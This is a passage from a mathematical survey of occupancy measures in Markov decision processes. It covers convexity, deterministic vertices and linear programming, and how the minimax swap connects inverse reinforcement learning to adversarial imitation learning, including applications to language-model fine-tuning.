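Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations, for the same reason as before. For the converse, let $\pi_h(a \mid s) = \mu_h(s,a)/\mu_h(s)$ wherever the denominator is positive. This policy has the same state distribution as $\mu$ at step 1. If the state distributions agree at step $h$, so do the state-action distributions, and the constraint then makes the state distributions agree at step $h+1$. By induction, the policy's occupancy measure equals $\mu$ at every step. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this correspondence to turn planning under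 constraints into a linear program.

The imitation payoff is still linear when each step has its own reward, as in Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*.

If the reward is the same at every step, only the sum of the $\mu_h$ matters. The set of possible sums is still a polytope, because summing over steps is linear. But normalising the sum does not generally recover a policy that produces it. Suppose an agent has two steps and can stay in its starting state or leave for good. If it stays and then leaves, each action has a total occupancy of 1 in the starting state. Normalising this gives a policy that stays half the time. An agent following that policy is still in the starting state at step 2 only half the time, so the total for each action is $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. Recovering the original policy requires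 normalising each $\mu_h$ separately.

Grand-Clément points out that we can treat both cases alike by making a separate copy of every state for each time step. A policy that varies with time then becomes a stationary policy on the larger set of states.

### Tossing a coin at the start

The flow constraints prove convexity directly, because if the occupancy measures $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ satisfy them, so does any weighted average of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Another proof doesn't use these constraints. Before the first step, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$, then follows $\pi_1$ throughout if it lands heads and $\pi_2$ throughout if it lands tails. Its expected time on each state-action pair is then $\lambda \mu_1(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\mu_2(s,a)$. So if the learner can toss a coin and remember the result, its occupancy set is convex.

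Syed and Schapire's randomised learner does exactly this. Syed and colleagues later showed that it can do without the memory. Averaging the occupancy measures and normalising gives the stationary policy

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda \mu_1(s)\, \pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\mu_2(s)\, \pi_2(a \mid s)}{\lambda \mu_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\mu_2(s)}.$$

In each state, the policy that produces a mixture of two occupancy measures averages the two original policies' action probabilities, with weights that depend on how much time each policy spends in that state. Using the same weights in every state generally produces a different occupancy measure.

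A two-step example shows the difference. In the first state $s_0$, action $R$ leads to state $y$ and action $L$ leads to state $x$. Both actions are available again at the second step. Policy 1 always plays $R$, and policy 2 always plays $L$. The table gives the probability of each state-action pair.

| | $(s_0,R)$ | $(s_0,L)$ | $(y,R)$ | $(y,L)$ | $(x,R)$ | $(x,L)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
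| Policy 1 | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Policy 2 | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| Average of action probabilities | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/4$ | $1/4$ | $1/4$ | $1/4$ |
| Average of occupancies | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $0$ | $0$ | $1/2$ |

Averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that plays $R$ half the time in every state. It reaches $y$ with probability $1/2$ and plays $R$ there half the time, so the mass on $(y,R)$ is $1/4$. Averaging the occupancies instead gives a mass of $1/2$ on $(y,R)$. The policy behind the last row also plays $R$ half the time in $s_0$, but it always plays $R$ in $y$ and $L$ in $x$. Only policy 1 reaches $y$, so policy 1 gets all the weight in that state.

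If the only reward is 1 for $(y,R)$, these two masses are also the policies' values, so value is again not concave in the policy. The occupancy set is still convex, because some other policy attains the average occupancy measure.

If both first actions led to a single state $z$, the coin toss would produce only the action sequences $RR$ and $LL$. The stationary policy $\hat{\pi}$ would play each action with probability $1/2$ in both states, so all four sequences would be equally likely. The occupancies would still agree, since each action has probability $1/2$ at each step under both the coin toss and $\hat{\pi}$.

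Pooling demonstrations from the two drivers at the tree gives the same occupancies as one driver who tosses a coin, so a learner that can use any policy can match them exactly. Laroche and colleagues make a similar point about medical records. Different doctors often treat the same patient, but analyses that assume a single memoryless policy produced the data can still be valid.

Both proofs require the transition probabilities to stay fixed when the policy changes. In the flow constraints, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ has to be the same for both policies, or their measures would solve different equations and the average might solve neither. In the coin toss, an agent following $\pi_1$ has to face the same transitions as it would if $\pi_2$ had never been an option. This assumption can fail when transitions depend on what a whole population does.

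### Vertices and deterministic policies

A vertex of a polytope is a point that is not halfway between two other points of the polytope. The vertices of the occupancy set are exactly the measures of deterministic stationary policies.

A deterministic policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ is a vertex. Suppose $\mu$ is the midpoint of two measures $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ in the set. Since occupancies cannot be negative, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ must both be zero wherever $\mu$ is zero, so they are positive only at states the policy visits and for the actions it takes there. Normalising either one over actions therefore gives the original policy at every state where that measure is positive, so both equal $\mu$.

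For the converse, suppose a stationary policy $\sigma$ randomises in some state $y$ that it visits. For each action $a$ that $\sigma$ may take in $y$, let $\sigma_a$ be the policy that always plays $a$ in $y$ and otherwise agrees with $\sigma$. Take a weighted average $\nu$ of the measures of these policies, with weights proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(a \mid y)}{\mu^{\sigma_a}(y)}.$$

The denominator is positive because the first visit to $y$ does not depend on what the agent does there. The time $\nu$ puts on $(y,a)$ is the weight of $\sigma_a$ times $\mu^{\sigma_a}(y)$, and this product is proportional to $\sigma(a \mid y)$. So normalising $\nu$ gives back $\sigma$ in state $y$, and also in every other state, because all the $\sigma_a$ agree with $\sigma$ there. Therefore $\nu$ is the measure of $\sigma$. Since $\nu$ is an average of several different measures, it can't be a vertex. Denardo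 and colleagues give this weighting formula and call the operation splitting at a state.

Splitting at one state after another turns any randomised policy into a mixture of deterministic ones. A policy that randomises between two actions in each of ten states could be split into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ deterministic policies, but Denardo and colleagues show that 11 are enough. These 11 can be arranged in a sequence where each policy differs from the next in only one state.

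A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at some vertex, so for any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. When the learner moves first, however, the point closest to the expert's occupancy measure may be in the interior of the polytope, and no deterministic policy has an occupancy measure there.

### Linear programming

Finding the best policy for a known reward means maximising $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ subject to the flow constraints. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, for which efficient general-purpose solvers exist. It is the dual of the more common linear program for Markov decision processes, in which the variables are the values of the states.

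Operations researchers used these ideas well before imitation learning researchers did. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* is an early operations research note on finding the policy with the lowest long-run cost under linear constraints on state-action frequencies. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) trace the modern treatment of control as convex optimisation over occupancy measures to Vivek Borkar. Syed and colleagues credit the linear program to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook and note that a 2002 handbook contains a result equivalent to their correspondence between policies and measures.

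Their own contribution was to put the whole imitation game into one linear program. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The adversary's best reply to a policy is then always a single one of these. With the payoff $F$ used here, the learner solves

$$\min_{\mu,\, v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)\, r_i(s,a) \le v \;\; \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k,$$

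together with the flow constraints, and normalises the solution to get a policy. The number $v$ is the worst-case gap.

Syed and colleagues compared the linear program with Syed and Schapire's earlier algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the weights on the rewards and finds the best policy for them. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 known rewards, the linear program took about 11 seconds. Versions of the earlier algorithm took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds, depending on how they found the best policy.

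The linear program is faster than the earlier algorithm, but it did not always find the better policy. In a driving simulator, one expert drove fast but often collided with other cars and left the road. With the true reward drawn at random, the average value was 8.25 for this expert, 8.84 for the linear program's policy, and 9.83 for the earlier algorithm's policy. The two methods have the same worst-case guarantee, but when several policies beat the expert, the linear program chooses poorly among them.

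### Long-run averages

Some problems have no discounting and no final step, and the agent cares about its average reward per step. The occupancy measure then records the long-run fraction of time on each state-action pair. Zahavy and colleagues give the corresponding polytope:

$$\mu(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) = 1, \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

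Stationary policies do not always reach every point in this polytope. Suppose an agent starts in state $s_1$, where it can stay or move permanently to $s_2$. If it stays with probability 1, it spends all its time in $s_1$. If it stays with any lower probability, it eventually leaves, and its long-run share of time in $s_1$ is 0. Stationary policies therefore produce only two distributions, all $s_1$ or all $s_2$, while the polytope is the whole segment between them.

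This can create a duality gap even though the learner may randomise. Suppose the expert tosses a coin at the start and either stays forever or leaves at once, so that in expectation it spends half its time in each state. With rewards between −1 and 1, both of the learner's distributions are at distance 1 from the expert's, but their convex hull contains the expert's distribution, so the duality gap is 1.

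This problem does not arise with discounting. A learner that stays with probability $p$ spends a fraction $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma p)$ of its discounted time in $s_1$. This fraction is one half if the learner leaves with probability $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ at each step, which is about 11% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1% for $\gamma = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the required probability approaches 0, but a learner that leaves with probability 0 spends all its time in $s_1$ instead of half.

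Richer policies restore convexity. The learner could copy the expert's coin toss or use a time-dependent policy that leaves with probability $1/2$ at the first step and stays from then on. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* shows that any feasible target can be achieved by switching once from one stationary policy to another at a random time. Adding states can also help. If $s_1$ had a second copy where the agent could only stay, a stationary policy could move to the copy or to $s_2$ with equal probability.

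In every finite problem with a fixed starting distribution, the long-run frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) uses the fact that this set is the convex hull of the frequencies of deterministic stationary policies. The set can be smaller than the polytope. For example, if there are two states and the agent can never leave either, the polytope contains every division of time between them, but only the division given by the starting distribution is possible.

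Other conditions make stationary policies sufficient, or nearly so. One is the unichain condition, which requires every deterministic stationary policy to have a single group of states that the agent eventually stays in and keeps revisiting. Under this condition, the occupancy measures of stationary policies fill the polytope. The condition fails in the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, because an agent that always stays remains in whichever state it started in. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* was written to remove the unichain restriction from earlier work.

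Mannor and Tsitsiklis study a weaker condition, under which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The occupancy measures of all policies then fill the polytope from any starting point, but those of stationary policies may miss part of its boundary. In their example, the agent can stay in either of two states or switch between them. By making each stay longer than the last, it can spend half its time in each state while the fraction of time it spends switching goes to zero. A stationary policy that starts in one of the states cannot do this, but it can come as close as desired by switching with a small enough probability. The missing points therefore do not change the value of the imitation game, although the learner may have no best policy.

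The coin toss gives the right frequencies only on average. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, any single run ends up entirely in one state or the other. Under Mannor and Tsitsiklis's condition, for each point of the polytope there is a policy that makes the frequencies within a single run converge to that point with probability 1.

### Continuous states

When states or actions are continuous, sums become integrals and there are infinitely many flow constraints. The occupancy set is no longer a polytope, but for discounted problems it is still convex, by the same coin-toss argument. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states that, under the field's usual technical conditions, every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy.

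Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by $\mu(s)$ no longer works when every individual state has probability zero. Laroche and colleagues instead use a Radon–Nikodym derivative, the density of one measure relative to another. It determines the policy except on a set of states where the agent spends no time in total. Their theorem also covers undiscounted problems, provided the state space can be divided into countably many pieces, each with finite occupancy. Some such condition is necessary because an undiscounted agent could stay in a single state forever, playing $a$ once and $b$ from then on. No stationary policy has the same occupancies, since it would play $a$ either never or infinitely often.

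Convexity holds under weaker conditions than compactness. With one state, one step and the positive integers as actions, the occupancy set is the set of all probability distributions over the positive integers. This set is convex but not compact, and it is the strategy set in Wald's game, where the minimax swap fails. Piunovskiy and Zhang rule this out by assuming that the set of actions is compact and that the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action. Under these conditions, the set of probability distributions over trajectories is compact as well as convex.

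Deterministic policies can achieve more when states are continuous. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that if no single state ever has positive probability, then for any finite list of rewards, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of values that randomised ones can. Suppose the state is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and the expert plays $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. If rewards depend only on the action, a learner can match the expert by playing $a$ below $1/2$ and $b$ above it.

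But this doesn't make the set of deterministic occupancy measures convex. If the adversary can choose any reward between −1 and 1 in every state, it can reply in each state as it did in the one-state game, and the duality gap is again 1. If it could choose only from finitely many known rewards and their weighted averages, the gap would be 0.

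## How does the swap turn reward learning into imitation?

Inferring a reward from an expert and then optimising a policy for it is one order of play in the imitation game, and copying the expert is the other. The two problems have the same value, but a further condition is needed to make them produce the same policy.

### From a distance to a reward

The simplest derivation starts with a distance. Ramponi and colleagues take a finite horizon of $H$ steps and add up the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. For each step, this is the total variation distance, up to a factor of 2. The learner's problem is

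$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \big|\mu_h^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \mu_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big|.$$

The first step removes the absolute values. For any number $x$, $|x|$ is the largest value of $xf$ with $f$ between −1 and 1. Choosing a separate $f_h(s,a)$ for every step, state and action turns the sum into

$$\max_{|f| \le 1} \sum_{h,s,a} \big(\mu_h^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \mu_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big) f_h(s,a).$$

This uses no facts about policies, but the adversary must be free to pick each $f_h(s,a)$ separately.

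The second step is to treat $f$ as a reward. Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, the sum is the expert's value minus the learner's, and the learner's problem becomes $\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \big(J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)\big)$.

Convexity enters in the third step, which swaps min and max. The occupancy set and the set of bounded rewards are both convex and compact, and the payoff is linear in each. The expert's value does not depend on $\pi$, so after the swap the problem is

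$$\max_{|f| \le 1} \Big( J(\pi_E, f) - \max_{\pi} J(\pi, f) \Big).$$

The inner problem is now ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

Ramponi and colleagues justify the swap by the linearity of the payoff. They mention the convexity of the occupancy set only later, when they discuss transitions that depend on a population. Linearity alone isn't enough. In the one-state game with deterministic policies, the payoff is also linear in both the occupancy measure and the reward, but the duality gap is 1.

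The reward also has to vary with time. Suppose there is one state and two steps, and the expert plays $a$ and then $b$. A learner that plays $b$ and then $a$ is at distance 4 from the expert, the largest possible. But both play each action once, so any reward that stays the same at both steps gives them the same total.

Matching occupancy measures gives a better guarantee than matching action probabilities. If the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon H$ under any reward between −1 and 1, because the true reward is one of the adversary's options. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. For an average error of $\varepsilon$ in these action probabilities, Ramponi and colleagues give a bound of order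 $\varepsilon H^2$. This bound is larger because an early mistake can take the learner to states where it has no demonstrations to follow.

### Reinforcement learning on an inferred cost

Ho and Ermon derived a more general result that covers many distances at once. They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and an infinite discounted horizon. They also add two terms to the game. A convex function $\psi(c)$, the regulariser, is a penalty on the adversary's choice of cost. The causal entropy

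$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

is a bonus for the learner that grows as its actions become less predictable. Inverse reinforcement learning picks a cost $\tilde{c}$ that attains

$$\max_{c} \Big( -\psi(c) + \min_{\pi} \Big( -H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a) \Big) - \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\, c(s,a) \Big),$$

and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises total cost minus entropy under $\tilde{c}$. Ho and Ermon prove that this policy also minimises

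$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*\big(\mu^{\pi} - \mu^{\pi_E}\big), \qquad \text{where } \psi^*(x) = \sup_{c} \Big( \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) - \psi(c) \Big).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. Here it is the most that the adversary can gain from a difference in occupancy measures after subtracting the penalty. The inferred cost no longer appears, so we can search for the policy directly.

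The proof begins by replacing policies with occupancy measures $\mu$. Total cost is linear in $\mu$, and entropy is strictly concave in $\mu$. Entropy is concave because the policy that produces an average of two measures averages their action probabilities in each state, weighted by the time each spends there, and the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. The two quantities are equal only if the two policies agree in every state that both visit. Then a single policy produces both measures, so they are the same.

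The payoff is now

$$L(\mu, c) = -\bar{H}(\mu) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\, c(s,a),$$

where $\bar{H}(\mu)$ is the entropy of the policy behind $\mu$. It is strictly convex in $\mu$ and concave in $c$. The occupancy set is convex and compact, and the set of all costs is convex but unbounded. Sion's theorem requires only one of the sets to be compact, so the swap is valid. If the learner commits first, maximising over $c$ gives $-\bar{H}(\mu) + \psi^*(\mu - \mu^{\pi_E})$, the imitation objective. If the adversary commits first, the problem is inverse reinforcement learning.

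It remains to show that the two problems lead to the same policy. Let $V$ be the common value, $\mu_A$ the learner's best first move and $\tilde{c}$ the adversary's. Then

$$V = \sup_{c} L(\mu_A, c) \;\ge\; L(\mu_A, \tilde{c}) \;\ge\; \min_{\mu} L(\mu, \tilde{c}) = V,$$

so $\mu_A$ is a best reply to $\tilde{c}$. A strictly convex function has only one minimiser on a convex set, so it is the only best reply, and reinforcement learning on $\tilde{c}$ must find it.

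Ho and Ermon's min-max problem is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) describes it as nonconvex and nonconcave, which is true when the variables are the weights of the neural networks that represent the policy and the cost in practice.

The proof also requires fixed transition probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses a similar change of variables where transitions depend on a whole population, but the population stays fixed at the expert's distribution, so a single learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

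### What the regulariser chooses

The simplest regulariser is 0 for costs in some class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for all others. The adversary then has to stay in $\mathcal{C}$, and $\psi^*$ is the largest amount by which the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's for any cost in the class. Apprenticeship learning minimises this excess. Different classes lead to different methods:

| Costs the adversary may choose | What the learner minimises, apart from entropy |
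|---|---|
| Any cost, with no penalty | Infinite unless the occupancy measures match exactly |
| Any cost between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute differences in occupancy |
| Combinations of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between the two vectors of total features |
| Weighted averages of known costs | Largest excess over the expert on any one of those costs |

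The third row is feature matching, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. If the features are the driver's total time speeding and total time off the road, the learner tries to match the expert on both. The last row is Syed and Schapire's worst-case game. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) adds further cases. For example, if the cost can't change faster than the distance between state-action pairs, the learner minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's.

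Ho and Ermon point out drawbacks at both ends of the table. With finite data, most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the demonstrations, so exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. With only a few features, a learner can match every total and still behave differently from the expert. Their alternative allows any negative cost, with the penalty

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) \Big( -c(s,a) - \log\big(1 - e^{c(s,a)}\big) \Big).$$

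For each state-action pair that the expert visits, the penalty is lowest when the cost is $-\log 2$. It grows without limit as the cost approaches 0 or becomes very negative. In the conjugate, the term $-\mu^{\pi_E} c$ cancels, leaving $\mu^{\pi} c + \mu^{\pi_E} \log(1 - e^{c})$ for each state-action pair. Writing $D = e^c$, which is between 0 and 1, gives

$$\psi_{GA}^*\big(\mu^{\pi} - \mu^{\pi_E}\big) = \sup_{D} \sum_{s,a} \Big( \mu^{\pi}(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big).$$

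This is the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The best classifier is $D = \mu^{\pi}/(\mu^{\pi} + \mu^{\pi_E})$. Substituting it gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they match. The resulting method is generative adversarial imitation learning, which alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy against it.

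Ho and Ermon tested the new method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, in which a humanoid has to learn to walk, the expert's average score was 9,575. With 80 demonstrations, the new method scored 10,201, while feature matching and the worst-case method scored about 5,100 each. On a four-legged walker, those two methods did worse than random actions. On a target-reaching task, however, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the new method.

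Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to language models in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They study self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to distinguish human-written responses from those of its own previous version. They treat a whole response as a single action, so there are no transitions. If the model can represent every distribution over responses to each prompt, the learner's set is convex.

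In their framework, an existing self-play method corresponds to total variation with a reward that has no effective bound. They add a penalty on the squared reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's responses. With weight $k/2$ on each average, the adversary's best reward for response $y$ is

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y) - \pi(y)}{k\,\big(\pi_E(y) + \pi(y)\big)},$$

which always lies between $-1/k$ and $1/k$. The penalty depends on the learner's policy, unlike Ho and Ermon's $\psi(c)$, but the swap is still valid because the payoff is linear in the policy and concave in the reward.

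After three rounds of training on a 4-billion-parameter model, the new method averaged 66.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for the earlier self-play method and 64.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it led both by only about 0.7 percentage points. These scores do not test the swap itself, because the theoretical guarantee covers the average of the models from all rounds, while the experiments evaluate the latest model.

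### Why equal values do not return the expert's policy

The formula for $r(y)$ gives every response a reward of zero once the learner matches the expert. In the basic imitation game, if the learner can use the expert's policy, both values are 0, so a reward of zero everywhere is always an optimal first move. Every policy, including the worst imitation, is a best reply to this reward, as in the one-state game with equal rewards.

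A constant cost has the same effect because every policy is optimal for it, as Jarboui and Perchet (2021) observe in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*. Generative adversarial imitation learning produces such a cost when the occupancy measures match, because the best classifier then gives probability $1/2$ everywhere and the cost is $\log(1/2)$ for every state-action pair.

The problem also occurs in practice. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a language model to reason by using a critic to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. If the critic judges one answer at a time, it is reduced to guessing as the model improves, and its rewards become noisy and uninformative. The paper therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and allows it to declare a tie. On a set of mathematics problems,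 the resulting 7-billion-parameter model was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative that did not use an answer checker. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), also motivated by training instability, searches for better ways to turn the classifier's output into a reward, using a language model to propose candidates.

One way to avoid a trivial reward is to penalize costs that are far from a prior guess, as Junca and Leiva do. This helps to choose among the many costs that could explain the expert, but a unique cost doesn't guarantee a unique policy. Suppose the expert plays $a$ and $b$ half the time each, and the prior guess is that $a$ costs 1 and $b$ costs 0. With a weak quadratic penalty, the only optimal cost is $1/2$ for both actions, and every policy is again a best reply.

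Rewarding the learner for entropy removes the ambiguity, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bonus for randomness does. A cost of zero everywhere is then optimal only if the expert acts as randomly as possible. For any other expert, the adversary must choose a cost that steers the learner towards the expert's behaviour.

When $\psi$ is constant, Ho and Ermon show that the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly. This isn't true for every regulariser. Take one state and two actions, an expert that plays $a$ with probability $3/4$, and the penalty $\psi(c) = \tfrac12(c_a^2 + c_b^2)$. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$, it minimises

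$$p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p) + (p - 3/4)^2,$$

and the solution is $p \approx 0.58$. The learner gives up some accuracy in exchange for more entropy, and the penalty stops the adversary from charging enough to prevent this.

In an analysis of language model training, *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) states that the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures match at the saddle point for a convex regulariser. It uses this to bound the error in an inferred reward by the distance between the two measures. But for the strongly convex regularisers in its theorem, the measures match only if the expert is already the learner's best reply to the reward with the smallest penalty. The argument still works if the distance is measured from the saddle-point policy's measure instead of the expert's.

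### Maximum likelihood and a missing maximum

With entropy but no regulariser, there is a simple formula for what the adversary maximises. For a reward $r = -c$, the learner's best reply is

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here $V(s)$ is the largest expected total of reward and entropy from state $s$ onwards. The adversary's payoff is the expert's total reward minus the learner's best total from the start, $\sum_s p_0(s) V(s)$. By the flow constraints for the expert's measure, this second term equals $\sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big(V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')\big)$. The payoff is therefore

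$$\sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) \big( Q(s,a) - V(s) \big) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) \log \pi_r(a \mid s).$$

So the adversary performs maximum likelihood estimation, choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions as likely as possible under the learner's reply.

Li, Vu and colleagues derive the equivalent result for language models, where each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to the text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in expert responses, so it implicitly learns a reward for every token. They extract this reward by comparing the fine-tuned model with a version from halfway through training, then use the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting models outperformed the fine-tuned ones in direct comparisons.

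Cai and colleagues start from the same objective but learn a reward for a different reason. Their model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and many different chains could lead to the expert's answer. Calculating the probability of that answer would require summing over all of them, which is infeasible. A learned reward avoids this calculation because it scores only the answer.

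The likelihood formula also shows when the adversary has no best choice. Suppose there is one state, one step and two actions, and the expert always plays $a$. Let $d = c_b - c_a$ be the extra cost of $b$, and let the learner play $a$ with probability $p$. The payoff is

$$p \log p + (1-p) \log(1-p) + (1-p)\, d.$$

If the learner commits first, any $p$ below 1 lets the adversary make the payoff as large as it likes by raising $d$. At $p = 1$ the payoff is 0 whatever the cost, so the min-max value is 0. If the adversary commits first, the learner replies with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, and the payoff is

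$$-\log\big(1 + e^{-d}\big).$$

This is negative for every finite $d$ and approaches 0 as $d$ grows. The max-min value, taken as a supremum, is also 0, but no finite cost attains it. At $d = 5$ the learner plays $a$ about 99.3% of the time, and at $d = 10$ about 99.995%.

With no regulariser, an optimal cost exists exactly when the expert gives every action positive probability in every state it visits. The cost $-\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ is then optimal. If the expert never takes some action in a state it visits, this cost would be infinite for that action, so no optimal cost exists. The minimax and maximin values are still equal, and the learner still has a best first move, but there is no saddle point. Ho and Ermon's result does not apply in this case, because it describes the policy that reinforcement learning finds from an optimal cost.

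The trouble arises because a deterministic expert's measure lies on the boundary of the occupancy set. Convex optimisation has standard conditions that rule this out. *DexDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from one safe expert and one high-performing expert, states the condition that the solutions of the flow constraints must include a point in the relative interior of the set on which the objective is defined, meaning a point not on its boundary. In the example with two actions, the only measure that matches the expert is an endpoint of the segment of possible measures. The values are still equal because the occupancy set is compact, but the adversary's maximum does not exist.

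Limiting the costs to between $-B$ and $B$ restores the maximum, since $d$ can then be at most $2B$. The learner plays $a$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2B})$, which is 88% for $B = 1$ and 99.8% for $B = 3$. It no longer matches the deterministic expert, but it could still match an expert that plays $a$ three quarters of the time, because that requires $d = \log 3 \approx 1.1$.

A different kind of entropy keeps both the maximum and the exact match. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) replaces $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with $\tfrac12(1 - \pi(a \mid s))$. In the example, the entropy is then $p(1-p)$ and the payoff is $(1-p)(d-p)$. The learner's best reply is $p = (1+d)/2$ for $d$ between −1 and 1, and it always plays $a$ when $d$ is 1 or more. A finite cost therefore recovers the deterministic expert. This works because the slope of this entropy stays finite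 as $p$ approaches 1. The slope of the usual entropy becomes infinite, so under that entropy the learner always gains by leaving a tiny probability on $b$.

### Other goals than imitation

The swap also works for goals that have nothing to do with an expert. Zahavy and colleagues study convex Markov decision processes, in which the learner minimises any convex function $f$ of its occupancy measure. It might try to explore as evenly as possible, for example, or to stay close to a set of acceptable behaviours. With the conjugate $f^*$ defined as before,

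$$\min_{\mu} f(\mu) = \min_{\mu} \max_{\lambda} \Big( \sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\, \mu(s,a) - f^*(\lambda) \Big) = \max_{\lambda} \min_{\mu} \Big( \sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\, \mu(s,a) - f^*(\lambda) \Big).$$

The first equality holds because a convex function that does not jump up at its boundary is the upper envelope of the lines or planes below it. The second is the minimax swap, which requires the occupancy set to be convex. For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $-\lambda$.

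If $f$ isn't convex, the first equality fails. The game then replaces $f$ with the largest convex function below it, as happened with the penalty on randomising. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the game can still bound the best achievable $f$. The inner problem's value for any $\lambda$ is a lower bound, and the value of $f$ at any policy is an upper bound.

Solving for the best $\lambda$ first does not generally give the best policy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original problem. This happens even in exploration with one state and two actions, where the goal is to play each action half the time, but every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

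Ho and Ermon avoid this by leaving entropy in the learner's problem, which makes the best reply unique. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such entropy-regularised problems as convex programs over occupancy measures. Zahavy and colleagues instead change the reward each round and average the learner's occupancy measures. Suppose the goal is to minimise half the squared distance to an expert that plays $a$ and $b$ equally often. If the learner plays $a$ in the first round, the next reward is $-1/2$ for $a$ and $1/2$ for $b$, so the learner switches to $b$. The average of the two occupancy measures matches the expert's exactly, although neither policy is good on its own.

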